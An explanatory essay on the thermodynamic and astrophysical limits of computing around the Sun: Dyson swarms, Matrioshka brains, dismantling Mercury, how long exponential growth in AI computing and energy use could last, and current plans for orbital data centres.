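erasures per second = (4/3) × L/(k × T × ln 2) × (1 − T/T(Sun))

L is the Sun's output, k is Boltzmann's constant, T is the swarm's temperature and T(Sun) is the temperature of the Sun's surface, 5,772 kelvin. The last bracket is the share of sunlight that an ideal engine can turn into work, which is 93 percent at 390 kelvin. The factor of 4/3, which is missing from the 2020 paper, is needed because radiation carries away a third more entropy per joule than heat conducted into an object at the same temperature.

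The table applies this formula to complete spheres at four distances. The last column scales up Wright's estimate that a layer one centimetre thick at 1 au would take roughly the mass of Earth.

| Distance from the Sun | Temperature | Bits erased per second | Material for a 1 cm layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.39 au (Mercury) | 630 K | 0.8 × 10⁴⁷ | 0.15 Earths |
| 1 au (Earth) | 390 K | 1.3 × 10⁴⁷ | 1 Earth |
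| 1.8 au | 290 K | 1.7 × 10⁴⁷ | 3 Earths |
| 30 au (Neptune) | 72 K | 7 × 10⁴⁷ | 900 Earths |

To double the computing output of a large, cool swarm, its builders have to halve its temperature. Each square metre then radiates only a sixteenth as much heat, so the swarm needs 16 times the area and, at the same thickness, 16 times the material. Doubling the material therefore raises the output by only 19 percent. At Neptune's distance, even a one-centimetre layer would need twice the combined mass of all the planets.

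Starlight from the rest of the galaxy would keep even the largest swarm at about 4 kelvin or warmer, which limits the total to around 10⁴⁹ erasures a second. Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, calculated that the best radius for a computing shell was 629 light-hours, or about 4,500 au, with a temperature of 6 kelvin. He put its capacity at 1.2 × 10⁵⁰ erasures a second, but this must be a mistake, since the Sun's output is only enough to erase fewer than 10⁴⁹ bits a second at that temperature. His formulas give about 3.5 × 10⁴⁸. Sandberg considered such a shell far too large to build.

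If material is scarce, it can support more computing close to the Sun. A square metre of collector at Mercury's distance supports about four times as many erasures as one at Earth's distance, because the stronger sunlight more than makes up for the higher temperature. Wright therefore expects builders to place their first collectors as near the star as the equipment can survive, and to expand outwards only when the collectors begin to shade each other.

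### Does nesting help?

Bradbury designed the Matrioshka brain partly because a compact machine would overheat. In his July 1999 message *M-Brains trump J-Brains*, he pointed out that a computer the size of Jupiter could not use all of a star's power without melting. To radiate the Sun's output, its surface would have to be about 18,000 kelvin, three times as hot as the Sun's. He added that if the computer were fairly solid, pumping coolant through it would waste most of its energy. The Matrioshka brain's nested shells spread the computers out and reuse their waste heat.

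Wright found that the extra shells add nothing if the computers already work at the Landauer limit. By his formula, the number of erasures in the innermost shell is proportional to 1/T(shell) − 1/T(Sun). For each later shell, the temperature of the previous shell replaces that of the Sun. Suppose that an inner shell is at 1,000 kelvin and an outer one at 100. Their combined output is proportional to

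(1/1,000 − 1/5,772) + (1/100 − 1/1,000) = 1/100 − 1/5,772

The inner shell's temperature cancels out, so the outer shell alone could do just as much computing. If the engines are less efficient than the ideal, adding an inner shell reduces the total.

Nesting does help computers that work far above the Landauer limit, as today's do. Their energy use per operation depends on their design and hardly at all on temperature, so they benefit from reusing energy. After the first shell has used the sunlight, all of the energy remains as heat, and a cooler shell can extract work from it. Wright calculates that five shells, at 1,000, 300, 100, 30 and 10 kelvin, could together do work equal to 3.6 times the energy the star supplies. A single shell always does less work than the energy supplied.

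The first three of those shells provide 2.2 of the 3.6. The coldest shell would be about 1,500 au from the Sun and need more than two million times the area of a sphere at Earth's distance. A Matrioshka brain of two or three shells could therefore help builders with inefficient computers, but better computers would make the inner shells unnecessary.

### How much matter there is

Jupiter accounts for 70 percent of the planets' combined mass. The table shows the mass of each source spread over a sphere at Earth's distance from the Sun. The last column shows how long the Sun's entire output would take to pull the matter apart against its own gravity. The times for all bodies except Mercury and the Sun assume uniform density, so the true times for the giant planets are somewhat longer.

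| Source | Mass | Mass per square metre at 1 au | Solar output needed to take it apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid belt | 2.4 × 10²¹ kg | 8 g | under a second |
| Mercury | 3.3 × 10²³ kg | 1.2 kg | 80 minutes |
| Earth | 6.0 × 10²⁴ kg | 21 kg | a week |
| Jupiter | 1.9 × 10²⁷ kg | 7 tonnes | 170 years |
| All the planets | 2.7 × 10²⁷ kg | 9 tonnes | 190 years |
| The Sun | 2.0 × 10³⁰ kg | 7,000 tonnes | 30 million years |

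Most of this matter is hydrogen and helium, which make poor building materials. The four rocky planets together have about twice the mass of Earth, enough for some 40 kilograms per square metre.

Sunlight is a much tighter limit than mass. An AI chip such as the H100 uses roughly a kilowatt per kilogram. At that rate, 3.8 × 10²³ kilograms of processors would use all of the Sun's output. That is slightly more than the mass of Mercury and a seven-thousandth of the mass of all the planets. Turning all the planets into processors would leave 0.14 watts for each kilogram. At 290 kelvin, that power could erase 5 × 10¹⁹ bits a second. Lloyd estimates that a kilogram of ordinary matter could perform 10⁴⁰ operations a second if power and heat were not limits.

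Builders could still use extra matter to make larger, cooler radiators, or to run more circuits slowly so that each operation releases less heat. They could also store more data, because memory needs little power while it isn't being changed. According to *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013), a diamond that represents bits with two kinds of carbon atom could hold 5 × 10²² bits per gram. At that density, Mercury's mass would hold about 10⁴⁹ bits.

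The planets could also serve as fuel. Sandberg notes that a star fuses little of its hydrogen at any one time, and suggests that an advanced civilization might use artificial fusion instead. Fusing all of Jupiter's hydrogen would release as much energy as the Sun emits in about 70 million years. A civilization could use that energy at a thousand times the Sun's output, but it would last only 70,000 years, and radiators at the same temperature would need a thousand times the area.

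### Building a swarm from Mercury

Armstrong and Sandberg wanted to show how easily a civilization could send probes to other galaxies. They calculated that launching the probes would take the energy the Sun emits in about six hours. To collect it, they proposed turning Mercury into thin mirrors that focus sunlight onto heat engines or solar cells. Half of Mercury's mass, spread over a sphere at the planet's distance from the Sun, comes to 3.9 kilograms per square metre, equivalent to a layer of iron half a millimetre thick.

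The collectors send power back to Mercury, which lets machines launch more material and build more collectors. The timetable depends on five assumptions:

1. A third of the sunlight that reaches the collectors arrives at Mercury as usable power.
2. Work begins with one square kilometre of solar panels on the planet's surface.
3. A tenth of the power launches material into space, and the rest goes on processing or is lost.
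4. Turning material into collectors and placing them in orbit takes five years.
5. Half of Mercury's material is suitable for collectors.

On these assumptions, Mercury is gone after 31 years and 85 days, and most of its mass leaves in the last four years.

The five-year delay, not energy, limits how fast the project can grow. Sunlight at Mercury delivers about 9 kilowatts per square metre, of which 300 watts would go to launching material. Each square metre of collector requires launching almost eight kilograms, at nine megajoules per kilogram, so a finished collector supplies the launch energy for another one in less than three days. In five years, the first square kilometre of panels could launch enough material for several hundred more, and a few such rounds are enough to surround the Sun.

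This also means that mines, launchers and factories would have to multiply several hundredfold every five years. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that machines can do any task people can do, including building more machines, and they cite a 1980 NASA design for a self-replicating factory on the Moon. But they also describe a self-replicating space probe, designed the same year, that would take 500 years to copy itself, mainly because it gathered fuel slowly. Nobody has built a machine that can make a complete copy of itself from raw rock, so the five-year figure is a guess. If the delay were fifty years instead, the project would take centuries.

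In *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, the blogger thequantummilkman criticizes the plan because of the heat it would produce, which is a serious problem for the timetable. Lifting all of Mercury's matter against its gravity takes 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules. If that is a tenth of the energy used, releasing the remaining 1.6 × 10³¹ joules at the planet over four years would heat its surface to more than 10,000 kelvin. Even if all the processing took place in space and the launchers lost only 1 percent of the energy as heat, a surface at 1,000 kelvin would take more than a century to radiate that heat away.

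Bringing in large radiators or starting with asteroids would shorten the work. Asteroids have almost no gravity and far more surface per kilogram than Mercury. The asteroid belt has less than 1 percent of Mercury's mass, but that is enough for a thin film around the Sun. Three decades looks too short to dismantle Mercury, though doing it in a few centuries would not violate any known law of physics.

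### The costs of size

Packing a computer tightly shortens the distance that signals travel, but it also traps heat, because volume grows faster than surface area. Sandberg gives the largest radius of a solid sphere that cools only by radiating from its surface as 3σT⁴/P, where T is the surface temperature, P is the heat released per cubic metre and σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ W m⁻² K⁻⁴. If the surface can be no hotter than 1,000 kelvin, a sphere that releases one watt per cubic metre can have a radius of up to 170 kilometres. At one kilowatt per litre, the limit is 17 centimetres. A machine that uses the Sun's full output therefore has to be spread out, which means its signals have to travel farther.

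To compare signal delays in systems of different sizes, Sandberg divides the time a signal takes to cross a system by the time the system needs for one basic step. The ratio is about 1 for the human brain, whose steps take about a millisecond, and was 0.01 or less for the microprocessors of 1999. In a swarm at 1 au, which light takes 17 minutes to cross, a processor performing a billion steps a second would complete a trillion steps before a signal from the far side reached it, giving a ratio of 10¹².

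This does not rule out a single mind of that size. Sandberg points out that the human brain also copes with delays, because fast local systems handle most perception and movement while slower ones supervise them. He suggests that a very large mind could have more such levels, the highest working extremely slowly. But he estimates that a mind that thinks like a human at human speed could be at most 30,000 kilometres across.

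A sphere at Earth's distance has room for about 400 million discs of that width. If each disc works as a separate computer, it could perform about 3 × 10³⁸ erasures a second at the Landauer limit, enough for some 20 trillion times the world's AI computing of March 2026. The swarm would suit work that splits into independent parts, such as simulating many worlds or testing many designs.

### Dust around dying stars

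Laughlin, Adams and colleagues predict that in about a century, computing will need more power than Earth receives from sunlight. According to Centauri Dreams, they estimated that artificial computing now uses about 20 gigawatts, or 2 × 10⁻⁷ of the 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight that reach Earth. Its power use could therefore grow five-million-fold before it needed all of that sunlight. They also calculated that efficiency could improve by a factor of more than ten million. Together, these increases allow about 45 doublings of computing, so reaching the limit in a century implies one doubling every 2.2 years.

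According to *Bit operations*, a later post on Laughlin's blog, the energy efficiency of supercomputers has risen about a thousandfold in twenty years and at that rate would reach the Landauer limit in about fifty more. The combined speed of the ten fastest machines rose almost ten-thousandfold over the same twenty years, or about 13 doublings. Efficiency therefore accounted for about ten of those doublings, and higher power use for most of the rest.

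Researchers have proposed using dust clouds as computers. Grains of carbon and silicates from the wind of an ageing giant star would become tiny computing devices that communicate by radio. The star would supply the power and raw material, and its wind would carry the material into place, so nobody would have to dismantle a planet.

The best design, as Centauri Dreams describes it, has a size of about 220 au, a temperature of 150 to 200 kelvin and roughly the mass of Earth. Around one bright star, it could perform at most 3 × 10⁵⁰ bit operations a second, though entropy and communication delays would reduce this. Most of the gain over a swarm around the Sun comes from the star's brightness, because erasing that many bits at those temperatures takes more than a thousand times the Sun's output.

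The wind that delivers the dust also carries it away, so the builders would have to replace the whole computer about every 300 years. The star would remain in this phase for only about 10,000 years. If 220 au is the cloud's radius, a signal would take two and a half days to cross it. The Sun won't reach this stage for billions of years, so anyone wanting to build such a computer sooner would first have to travel to another star.

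## When would continued growth reach those limits?

Running every AI chip sold by the end of 2025 at full load would take about 30 gigawatts. Epoch AI got this figure by multiplying the number of each type of chip by its rated power, then multiplying the total by 2.5 to cover servers, networking and cooling. The Sun's output of 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts is about 53.5 doublings higher. AI hardware also uses about 600,000 times as much energy as the Landauer limit, so better efficiency could provide another 19.2 doublings of computing. If installed computing kept doubling at a constant rate, it would need all of the Sun's power after about 72.7 doublings. That would take 109 years if each doubling took 18 months, or 218 years if each took three years.

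Other estimates of the starting power are lower. Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026), which draws on the International Energy Agency (IEA), estimates that AI-focused data centres used 155 terawatt-hours in 2025. That is an average of 18 gigawatts over a year in which many chips arrived late in the year or ran below full load. Starting from 18 gigawatts delays the end by only about a year at the faster pace and two at the slower.

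### A timetable for power

The intermediate dates depend on how much of the growth comes from efficiency and how much from power. The table assumes that energy efficiency doubles every 2.7 years, the slower of Epoch AI's two rates, until it reaches the Landauer limit in about 2078. Extra power supplies the rest. Each column uses a different doubling time for installed computing, and all of them start from 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025.

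| AI's power use equals | Doublings of power | 9 months | 18 months | 2 years | 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The world's electricity generation in 2025 | 7 | 2033 | 2049 | 2078 | 2104 |
| All the energy people use today | 9 | 2036 | 2058 | 2083 | 2112 |
| All the sunlight that reaches Earth | 22 | 2049 | 2088 | 2109 | 2151 |
| The Sun's whole output | 53 | 2081 | 2135 | 2171 | 2244 |

If efficiency improved faster, the earlier dates would change but the last row would not, because it depends only on the total number of doublings. At 40 percent a year, the faster rate in Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, chips would reach the Landauer limit in about 40 years instead of 52, and AI would need less electricity in the meantime.

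If installed computing doubled every nine months, the pace Epoch AI found for recent chip sales, AI would need as much electricity by 2033 as the whole world uses now. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) estimates that AI data centres in the United States could draw 100 gigawatts by the end of the decade if the trend continues. All of American industry used an average of 120 gigawatts in 2025.

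The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projects slower growth, with AI-focused data centres tripling their electricity use between 2025 and 2030, or doubling it every 3.2 years. According to the paper, shortages of grid connections, gas turbines and high-bandwidth memory make faster growth less likely. If efficiency meanwhile doubles every 2.7 years, installed computing would double about every 17 months, so the 18-month column roughly matches the IEA's forecast to 2030.

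The 18-month column is much harder to defend after 2078. Until then, power use doubles every 3.4 years and better chips provide the rest of the growth in computing. Once chips stop improving, power use has to double every 18 months to keep computing on schedule, so builders of power stations and solar collectors would have to more than double their rate of growth. If power use kept doubling every 3.4 years, it would reach the Sun's output in about 2206 instead of 2135. If it slowed to the 2.3 percent a year that Murphy assumed for energy in general, the 53 doublings would take about 1,600 years.

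In the three-year column, efficiency would improve faster than computing grew, so AI's power use would fall to about 8 gigawatts by 2078 before it began to rise. AI's power use is currently rising fast, so three years makes more sense as a long-run average than as a forecast for the next few decades.

The efficiency limit is uncertain too. If reliable switching takes 50 times the Landauer limit, about six of the 19 efficiency doublings would be lost, and growth would require the Sun's entire output 9 years earlier at 18 months per doubling, or 18 years earlier at three years per doubling. If reversible computing cut energy use a thousandfold, it would add ten doublings, or 15 to 30 years.

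Building the swarm may take longer than the table allows. The Sun's total output is 31 doublings above the sunlight that reaches Earth, so at one doubling every 18 months, the swarm would have to be finished in 47 years. Half of its collectors would have to start operating in the last 18 months. Radiating away the heat from dismantling Mercury could alone take more than a century, though asteroids might supply enough material for a thin swarm.

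### Lloyd's much higher limit

Lloyd's limit of 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ logical operations per second per kilogram depends on the energy a computer contains, not the power it receives. For the whole mass of the solar system, including the Sun, the limit is about 10⁸¹ operations per second. The AI chips installed by March 2026 could perform about 1.4 × 10²⁵ logical operations per second. Reaching the limit from there would take 186 doublings, which is 279 years at 18 months each (until about 2305) or 557 years at three years each. Counting each of the chips' arithmetic operations as one logical operation would raise the 279 years to 291.

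This date is later than the one for the Sun's power because the limit ignores heat. A computer that ran on sunlight and performed 10⁸¹ operations per second could erase only one bit in every 8 × 10³³ operations. If the planets' mass were used as ordinary matter, Lloyd's estimate of 10⁴⁰ operations per second per kilogram would give a total of 3 × 10⁶⁷ operations per second. Growth would reach that rate after about 210 years at 18 months per doubling, but a computer running that fast on sunlight could still erase only one bit in every 2 × 10²⁰ operations.

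At the end of his paper, Lloyd estimated that Moore's law would take 250 years to close the gap of 40 orders of magnitude in speed between the computers of 2000 and his one-kilogram ultimate laptop, if the trend could continue, which he thought "highly unlikely". Forty orders of magnitude are 133 doublings, so 250 years implies one doubling every 23 months. By his figures, memory had only 21 orders of magnitude to grow, which would take about 130 years at the same pace.

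Lloyd's estimate of 250 years applies to increasing the computing power of a kilogram of matter, so it doesn't predict when anyone would build a solar-system computer. He also calculated that two more decades of exponential improvement would bring computers to the scale of individual atoms. Those two decades ended in 2020, but a transistor still contains many atoms.

### When would energy use reach its limits?

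Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, leave computing out of the calculation and ask how long energy use itself can grow. They start from the world's current use of 633 exajoules a year (an exajoule is 10¹⁸ joules), or about 20 terawatts. If energy use grows continuously at a rate r, the time until it reaches a limit is

t = k/r

where k is the natural logarithm of the limit divided by today's use. A limit a thousand times higher than today's use has a k of 6.9, so energy use growing at 3 percent a year would reach it in 230 years. For the stock of fuel and the speed of light, k also depends slightly on r.

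The table gives years from now, calculated from the values of k. The last column applies the 15 percent rate only to data centres, starting from the 485 terawatt-hours of electricity they used in 2025.

| Limit | k | All energy, 3% a year | All energy, 15% a year | Data centres alone, 15% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunlight reaching Earth | 9.1 | 303 | 61 | 100 |
| Waste heat warms Earth to 100 °C | 10.0 | 333 | 67 | 106 |
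| Deuterium in the oceans runs out | 20.4 to 22.0 | 680 | 147 | 186 |
| The Sun's whole output | 30.6 | 1,020 | 204 | 243 |
| Growth needs travel faster than light | 40.3 to 35.5 | 1,343 | 237 | 276 |

Deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, is a potential fuel for fusion. By one estimate, the oceans hold enough to supply the world for 25 billion years at today's rate of energy use, which is longer than the Sun will shine. If energy use grew by 3 percent a year, the same supply would last 680 years.

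A 1964 calculation by the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev provides a check on the figure for the Sun. Kardashev classified civilizations by their energy use, with Type II using the whole output of its star. He estimated that humanity would reach Type II in 3,200 years if its energy use grew by 1 percent a year, which corresponds to a k of 32. Energy use then grew by an average of 2.14 percent a year for 60 years, which reduces k by 1.3, to 30.7. This is almost exactly what Nachtrieb and Smith found.

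Their 15 percent scenario is less convincing because it takes the recent growth rate of data centres and immediately applies it to all energy use, including cars, heating and steelmaking. Data centres used about 1/360 of the world's energy in 2025, and at 15 percent a year they would need 39 years to reach today's world total. They would then reach the Sun's output in 243 years instead of 204. Starting from AI-focused data centres alone would add another eight years.

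Nachtrieb and Smith also say that AI used 1.5 percent of the world's electricity in 2024. The IEA's *Energy demand from AI* gives that share for all data centres, which also handle email, video and banking. AI's share in 2025 was about 0.5 percent, according to Our World in Data.

Their computer simulation avoids this mistake by assuming that AI's energy use grows at 15 percent and other uses grow at 2 percent. In the simulation, deuterium runs out in 2200, about 27 years later than their formula predicts when all energy use grows at 15 percent.

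Smith works at the rocket company Blue Origin, which could profit from moving industry into space. The paper cites rockets built by Blue Origin and SpaceX as progress towards that goal, and calls solar collectors in space "the obvious next step". Smith's employer is no reason to doubt the arithmetic, which anyone can check, but it is a reason for caution about the claim that expansion is becoming "a looming engineering necessity". Energy use could also stop growing, and the paper itself lists several things that might slow AI down, including higher electricity prices and a possible shortage of training text by 2032.

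### Waste heat on Earth

Almost all the energy people use ends up as heat, and Earth can get rid of it only by radiating it into space. Energy from fusion, nuclear fission or fossil fuels adds to the heat that Earth already absorbs from the Sun. The planet then warms until it radiates the extra heat as well. Because radiation increases with the fourth power of temperature, the human energy use that would warm Earth from temperature T₀ to T is

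D = P × ((T/T₀)⁴ − 1)

where P is the sunlight Earth absorbs, about 70 percent of what reaches it.

Nachtrieb and Smith set the limit at 100 °C, the boiling point of water. Their value of k implies a starting temperature of 255 kelvin (−18 °C), the temperature Earth would have without greenhouse gases. Starting from Earth's actual average of about 288 kelvin lowers k to 9.3, and growth of 3 percent a year would then reach the limit 23 years sooner.

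Dangerous warming would come much earlier. By the same formula, Earth would warm by 3 °C from 288 kelvin if people used about 260 times as much energy as they do today. Energy use would reach that level in 185 years if it grew by 3 percent a year, or in 37 years at 15 percent. The formula leaves out the extra water vapour in warmer air, which traps more heat, so the warming would come even sooner.

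Waste heat also makes the figures for deuterium unrealistic. At 3 percent growth, burning deuterium would boil the oceans that contain it about halfway through the 680 years. In the simulation, fusion remains in use until 2200, decades after its waste heat would have brought Earth to the boiling point of water.

Solar panels on Earth add little heat, because most of the sunlight they collect would have warmed the planet anyway. Power beamed down from collectors in space would add heat, and Earth could receive only about one part in 70 billion of the Sun's output this way before it warmed by 3 °C. Computing could therefore use most of the Sun's light only if almost all of the computers were in space too.

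### Growth at the speed of light

Once a civilization uses all of the Sun's output, it can grow further by collecting the light of other stars. If stars are spread evenly and nothing travels faster than light, its energy supply can grow no faster than the cube of the time since it began spreading to them.

Cubic growth always falls behind exponential growth. Between year 100 and year 1,000, the volume within reach grows a thousandfold. Over the same period, growth of 3 percent a year would multiply energy use by 5 × 10¹¹. Using each star more efficiently doesn't change this, because physics limits how much that can increase the total.

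The growth rate of a sphere's volume is three times the speed of its edge divided by its radius. Because the edge cannot move faster than light, a civilization with a radius of X light-years can grow by at most a fraction 3/X a year. Growth of 3 percent a year must slow once the radius reaches 100 light-years, and growth of 15 percent once it reaches 20. At the average density that Nachtrieb and Smith use, the stars within 100 light-years give off about 16,000 times as much light as the Sun. A civilization already using all the Sun's light could therefore keep growing at 3 percent a year for another 323 years. At 15 percent, the smaller sphere would allow another 33 years.

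Doubling every 18 months is continuous growth of 46 percent a year, so it cannot last beyond a radius of 6.5 light-years. Only a few stars are that close. The nearest is 4.2 light-years away, and by the time a ship moving at almost the speed of light reached it, the civilization would need the output of seven Suns.

Growth would slow even more after a thousand years or so. The Milky Way is a disc only about a thousand light-years thick near the Sun, so a larger sphere would contain a lot of empty space above and below the disc. The number of stars within reach would then grow roughly as the square of time, until the expansion reached the edge of the disc.

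### Krauss and Starkman's 600 years

Even cubic growth cannot continue forever, because the expansion of the universe is accelerating. In the long run, distances between galaxies that gravity does not hold together should grow exponentially. Anything more than about 14 billion light-years away (the speed of light divided by the expansion rate) then recedes faster than light. Krauss and Starkman calculated how much energy a civilization could ever collect in such a universe.

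"Universal Limits on Computation" describes self-copying machines that spread out at nearly the speed of light, turn all the matter they find into radiation and beam it home. The radiation must set out before expansion carries its source out of reach, so the machines can send energy back from only half of the 14 billion light-years they could otherwise cover. A sphere of half the radius has an eighth of the volume. Expansion also stretches the radiation on its way back, so on average only an eighth of its energy arrives. The civilization receives 1/64 of the energy of the matter within the full distance, or about 3.5 × 10⁶⁷ joules after a correction for the matter in today's universe.

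They divided the energy by the Landauer limit at the lowest temperature the universe will ever reach, which gives a total of 1.35 × 10¹²⁰ bits over the entire future. That temperature is about 3 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin, because an accelerating universe keeps some faint radiation, and cooling a computer below it would take more energy than it saved. The total would be about a sixth as large if the machines computed where they were and sent back only their answers, because each would have limited time before it lost contact.

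Krauss and Starkman give Moore's law a limit of 600 years, which matches the time needed to reach this total from a single bit, in about 400 doublings of 18 months. Starting from today's computers gives an earlier date. The AI chips installed by March 2026 could perform about 4 × 10³² logical operations a year. If each operation counts as one bit and the rate doubles every 18 months, the total passes 1.35 × 10¹²⁰ after about 430 years. If the rate doubles every three years, this takes about 865 years, so the 600-year limit also depends on the doubling time.

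Both figures compare growth over a few centuries with energy that would take billions of years to collect. They also assume that computers can run at the temperature of the distant future. At the sky's current temperature of 2.7 kelvin, the same 3.5 × 10⁶⁷ joules would be enough to erase only about 10⁹⁰ bits. That is 100 fewer doublings, so at 18 months per doubling, growth would reach the limit 150 years sooner.

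The speed of light would stop the growth long before then. A civilization that expanded at light speed for 600 years could collect the light of at most about 3.5 million Suns. If its energy use doubled every 18 months, it would need that much only 33 years after it began using all of the Sun's output. By that point, it could have reached stars with a combined output of about 600 Suns.

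## Would anyone do it, and is there any sign of it?

Physics limits how much computing the Sun could support, but we can't infer from that limit that anyone will want that much. People would have to keep wanting and paying for more long after they had billions of times today's supply.

### Reasons to keep expanding

Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, argue that nearly every goal is easier to reach with more resources. A civilization that values happiness can run more happy minds, and one that values knowledge can produce and store more of it. They therefore treat information processing as a rough measure of how much value of any kind a civilization could create. The argument works for open-ended goals, but someone who wants to cure a fixed list of diseases needs a lot of computing for a while and then very little.

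The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a moral version of the argument in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). Starlight that now disappears into empty space could instead support enormous numbers of happy lives, many of them simulated. Bostrom put reducing the risk of extinction ahead of speed, estimating that lowering it by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

Expansion might also happen without anyone valuing it. Moravec thought that the societies that expand fastest end up with most of the matter, and Hanson modeled such a race in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998). In his model, the colonists who leave the most descendants at the frontier are those who spend nearly everything on reaching the next star quickly, even if they enjoy life less than colonists who stay behind. The model applies only if nobody governs the frontier. A single authority could plausibly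 enforce a limit within one solar system, since light crosses Neptune's orbit in hours.

### What another doubling buys

The value of more computing depends on the problem. Encryption, for example, scrambles a message with a secret key, which is a string of random bits. An attacker who knows no shortcut has to try the keys one by one, and a key of n bits has 2ⁿ possible values. Doubling the attacker's computing therefore adds only one bit to the longest key they can find in a given time.

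Suppose that testing a key took a single logical operation, far fewer than it really takes. The AI chips installed by March 2026 could then try every 108-bit key in a year. A computer that used the Sun's whole output at the Landauer limit, at 290 kelvin, could do 10²² times as much computing, but the longest keys it could try in a year would be only 73 bits longer, at 181 bits. Many systems already use 256-bit keys, and the solar computer would need about 3 × 10²² years to try every possible one. The standard cipher, AES, scrambles data in 10 rounds with a 128-bit key and 14 rounds with a 256-bit key, so encrypting with the longer key takes only about 40 percent more work.

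The table compares this with two other uses. In a weather simulation, halving the distance between grid points requires eight times as many points and usually twice as many time steps, so the work rises 16-fold.

| Task | One doubling of computing buys | 73 doublings buy |
|---|---|---|
| Simulating separate worlds | twice as many worlds | 10²² times as many |
| Simulating the weather | grid points 16 percent closer together | grid points 300,000 times closer together |
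| Trying every secret key | one more bit | 73 more bits |

The points in a weather model would go from one kilometre apart to three millimetres apart, which is surely more detail than any forecast needs. Simulating separate worlds is the only use that would benefit in proportion to the added computing power, but someone would have to want the extra worlds.

Small gains can still be worth buying, though. Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that doubling the computing used for training cut a language model's prediction error by only about 3 percent. Companies have since spent heavily on repeated doublings, because a slightly lower error can let a model do much more valuable work. Diminishing returns stop growth only when the next step costs more than it is worth, and nobody knows where that point lies for AI.

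### Reasons to stop

People can also stop wanting more of something while plenty is left. The United States used slightly less energy in 2023 than in 2000, although its economy had grown by more than half. This is partly because other countries now make more of what Americans buy, but greater efficiency and a shift towards services also contributed.

Some writers expect advanced civilizations to stay small. In *Against the Empire* (2008), Milan Ćirković argued that they may be more like compact city-states, which make the best use of the resources they have, than like expanding empires. The futurist John Smart went further in *The Transcension Hypothesis* (2012) and predicted that civilizations turn inwards and build ever smaller and denser computers, until they reach conditions like those near a black hole. Making a computer more compact shortens signal delays but makes heat harder to shed.

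Others think people should leave most of the planets and asteroids as wilderness. In 2019, the astronomer Martin Elvis and the philosopher Tony Milligan proposed that industry use no more than an eighth of the solar system. They wanted a limit that would leave enough time to change course. If use of resources grows by 3.5 percent a year, a rate they compare with the Industrial Revolution, it doubles every 20 years, so a civilization that has reached one-eighth has 60 years left before it reaches the whole.

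Whether such a limit could hold depends on politics. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars countries from claiming the Moon or planets as territory, but governments disagree about how far it restricts mining. A limit would also have to be enforced for centuries against anyone who stood to gain by breaking it.

### Data centres in orbit

Companies have started to put AI computers in space, mainly because electricity on Earth is hard to get quickly. The first machines were tiny. In May 2025 the Chinese company ADA Space launched 12 computing satellites out of a planned 2,800. That November the American startup Starcloud put a single H100 chip into orbit and later used it to train a small language model.

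Google announced its own plan, Project Suncatcher, in the same month. Its example design is a cluster of 81 satellites that orbit 650 kilometres up, stay within a kilometre of the cluster's centre, and exchange data by laser. Google's engineers put one of their AI chips in a proton beam to imitate radiation in orbit. The memory began to malfunction only at nearly three times the dose they expected over five years. They calculated that if launch prices fell to $200 per kilogram, which they thought possible by the mid-2030s, launching the satellites could cost about as much as powering a data centre on Earth. Google planned to launch two test satellites by early 2027.

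SpaceX has by far the largest plan. On 30 January 2026 it asked the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) for permission to launch up to a million satellites. The FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX’s Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026) quotes the company's description of the system as a "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization", meaning one that uses its star's full power. The FCC conditionally approved the plan on 25 November. According to CircleID's *FCC Authorizes SpaceX’s Million-Satellite Orbital Data Center Constellation*, SpaceX must have one satellite working by November 2033, 100,000 by 2035, half a million by 2038 and all of them by 2040. SpaceX had asked to be exempt from such deadlines.

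*One Million Satellites, 175 Gigawatts* (Heffernan, 2026) estimates that each satellite's computers would use an average of 175 kilowatts, so a million satellites would use 175 gigawatts. SpaceX's web page for the project, *Starmind*, gives 120 kilowatts for the first model. Even 175 gigawatts is about a millionth of the sunlight that reaches Earth. The Sun's total output is 2 × 10¹⁵ times those 175 gigawatts, so a Type II civilization is another 51 doublings away. If AI's power use on Earth keeps doubling about once a year, it will grow by more than the constellation's 175 gigawatts by 2029, eleven years before the FCC's final deadline.

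The first model provides 70 kilowatts of computing per ton, so each satellite would weigh about two tonnes. If they last five years, the design life of SpaceX's Starlink communications satellites, keeping a million in orbit would mean launching about 550 a day, or 400,000 tonnes a year. All the world's rockets now launch a few thousand tonnes a year. SpaceX's *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026) relies on Starship, its largest rocket, eventually lifting "millions of tons" a year.

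Satellites this heavy would also make a poor Dyson swarm. At 70 kilowatts per ton, with panels that convert a quarter of the light to electricity, using the Sun's entire output would take 1.4 × 10²⁴ kilograms of hardware, about four times the mass of Mercury. A real swarm would need much lighter collectors, or chips that use more power per kilogram.

Amazon told the FCC that the plan was speculative. The approval does not settle whether it is, because the regulator considered commercial viability outside its remit, as Heffernan reports. The FCC also rejected objections from Amazon, the satellite operator Viasat and the American Astronomical Society, whose concerns included crowded orbits, debris and damage to astronomy. It capped the altitude at 1,002 kilometres where SpaceX had requested 2,000, but this changed little because the sample layout that SpaceX submitted in March, with 998,240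 satellites, already went no higher than 1,002. The FCC postponed a decision on how SpaceX may dispose of some satellites.

On 1 December NVIDIA announced Kyber Galaxy, an AI system for orbital data centres that fits 72 GPUs and 36 ordinary processors into a third of the usual space. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Nvidia and SpaceX want to put 72-GPU Kyber Galaxy in low Earth* that SpaceX is due to launch it in 2027. Starcloud and Blue Origin are waiting for FCC decisions on their own constellations.

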